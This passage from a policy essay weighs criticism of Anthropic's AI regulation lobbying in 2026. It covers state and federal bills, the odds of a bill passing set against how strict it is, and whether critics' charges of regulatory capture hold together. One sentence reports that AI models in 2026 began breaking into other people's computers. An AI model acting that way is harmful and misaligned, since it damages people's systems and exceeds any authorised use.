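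The dispute, like the forced withdrawal in June, may help explain the weak draft bill. People punished by officials for acting on conscience can honestly believe that the government should have to convince a judge before it stops a model. They can also forget that the next government may be trying to stop something truly dangerous. If that happened here, Anthropic's refusal would be evidence of good faith, but being punished for it would have made the company a worse adviser on enforcement.

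### Could a stronger law have passed?

Anthropic's defenders say that a company should seek the strongest law that can pass, since even a perfect bill protects nobody if it fails. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, failed in the Utah Senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration. This supports the defenders' argument, because if the White House could stop a Republican's bill in a Republican state, a developer had reason to ask for a milder one.

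Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so his bill evidently did not ruin his standing with voters. The political limits on AI regulation also change quickly. Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, all but five Illinois senators voted for mandatory audits.

The defence works if each bill's chance of passing is fixed. If a strict bill would prevent ten accidents and has a 20% chance of passing, while a moderate one would prevent five and has a 60% chance, the strict bill prevents two accidents on average and the moderate one three. Even someone who cares only about safety should then choose the moderate bill. But the chances depend partly on Anthropic. If its support would raise the strict bill's chance to 35%, that bill would prevent 3.5 accidents on average and become the better choice. By Amodei's own account, SB 1047 had little chance unless at least one large developer stopped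 opposing it, so a developer that withholds support because it expects a bill to fail may be helping to cause that failure.

A self-interested company would support a moderate bill too, so Anthropic's support for one proves little about its motives. The provisions it gave up are better evidence. A company that compromises to get a bill passed would drop the provisions that opponents object to most, while a self-interested company would drop those that burden it most. In Illinois, trade groups objected mainly to the audits, but Anthropic supported the audits, which suggests that it wanted more than the minimum. Its federal draft left out licences for evaluators even though a leading Republican had already put them in his bill, and that omission is hard to explain as a compromise to win votes.

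A realist should also welcome a stronger bill than they expected if it can pass. But Anthropic asked for less than New York's original RAISE Act required, even though the legislature had already passed that version. It has responded better to the Massachusetts proposal.

The most useful evidence would be records from the time, such as the stronger draft of SB 53 that Amodei has not published. If Anthropic accepted a weaker clause because it thought the stronger one could not pass, it can show that it first asked for the stronger one, who refused, and when it gave way. Amodei promised in October 2025 that Anthropic would "stand up for the policies we believe are right", and such records could show whether it did.

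### Too strict and too lenient

Critics often seem to disagree about what kind of regulation Anthropic wants. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Washington Examiner columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to keep its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. Doescher therefore expects Anthropic to want rules that keep others out, while Merchant expects it to want rules that require almost nothing of anyone.

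The two groups of critics cannot both be right about the same clause. A duty too light for Anthropic to notice is unlikely to bankrupt a well-funded challenger, and the laws so far exempt most poorly funded ones. SB 53 cannot both change nothing, as people who share Merchant's view might say, and damage start-ups, as Sacks says laws like it do. The draft bill poses the same problem for Doescher, because a court procedure that makes models hard to block would also protect a newcomer's models.

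The accusations are compatible when they concern different rules. Anthropic could want strict controls on the chips that its Chinese competitors need and a lenient procedure for suspending its own models. Each request would serve its interests, and each camp would be right about the request it criticizes. Critics who make this combined charge have to account for the requests that don't fit, especially the proposed speed limit on self-improving AI, which would restrict the leading companies most. In the August post, Amodei describes his aim as almost the reverse of the charge, to slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors".

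They could also both be right at different times. Anthropic might accept weak rules while it is trying to get ahead and ask for strict ones once it has a lead to protect. The timing loosely fits this explanation, because Anthropic's federal requests became much stricter during 2026, when the company was doing very well. But the timing fits a sincere explanation just as well, because the models also became more dangerous that year and began breaking into other people's computers.

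Both camps have been somewhat inconsistent. Masnick observes that some of the investors who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful AI models cheered when the Trump administration did it. People who object to any official power over AI should have been Anthropic's allies that week. Safety advocates want the government to be able to stop a model quickly, but most of them disliked the one time it did. They can reply that they want a lawful procedure run by competent people, but then they share more of Anthropic's concern about arbitrary power than their anger at the draft suggests.

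These critics disagree even more about remedies. Sacks wants no AI regulator, Merchant wants legislators to write the rules without the industry's drafts, and Elmore wants to stop frontier development. No change in Anthropic's lobbying could satisfy all three. A company that asked for harsh rules on its competitors and mild ones for itself would also be accused of seeking both too much regulation and too little, so facing both criticisms doesn't show that Anthropic has found a sensible middle.
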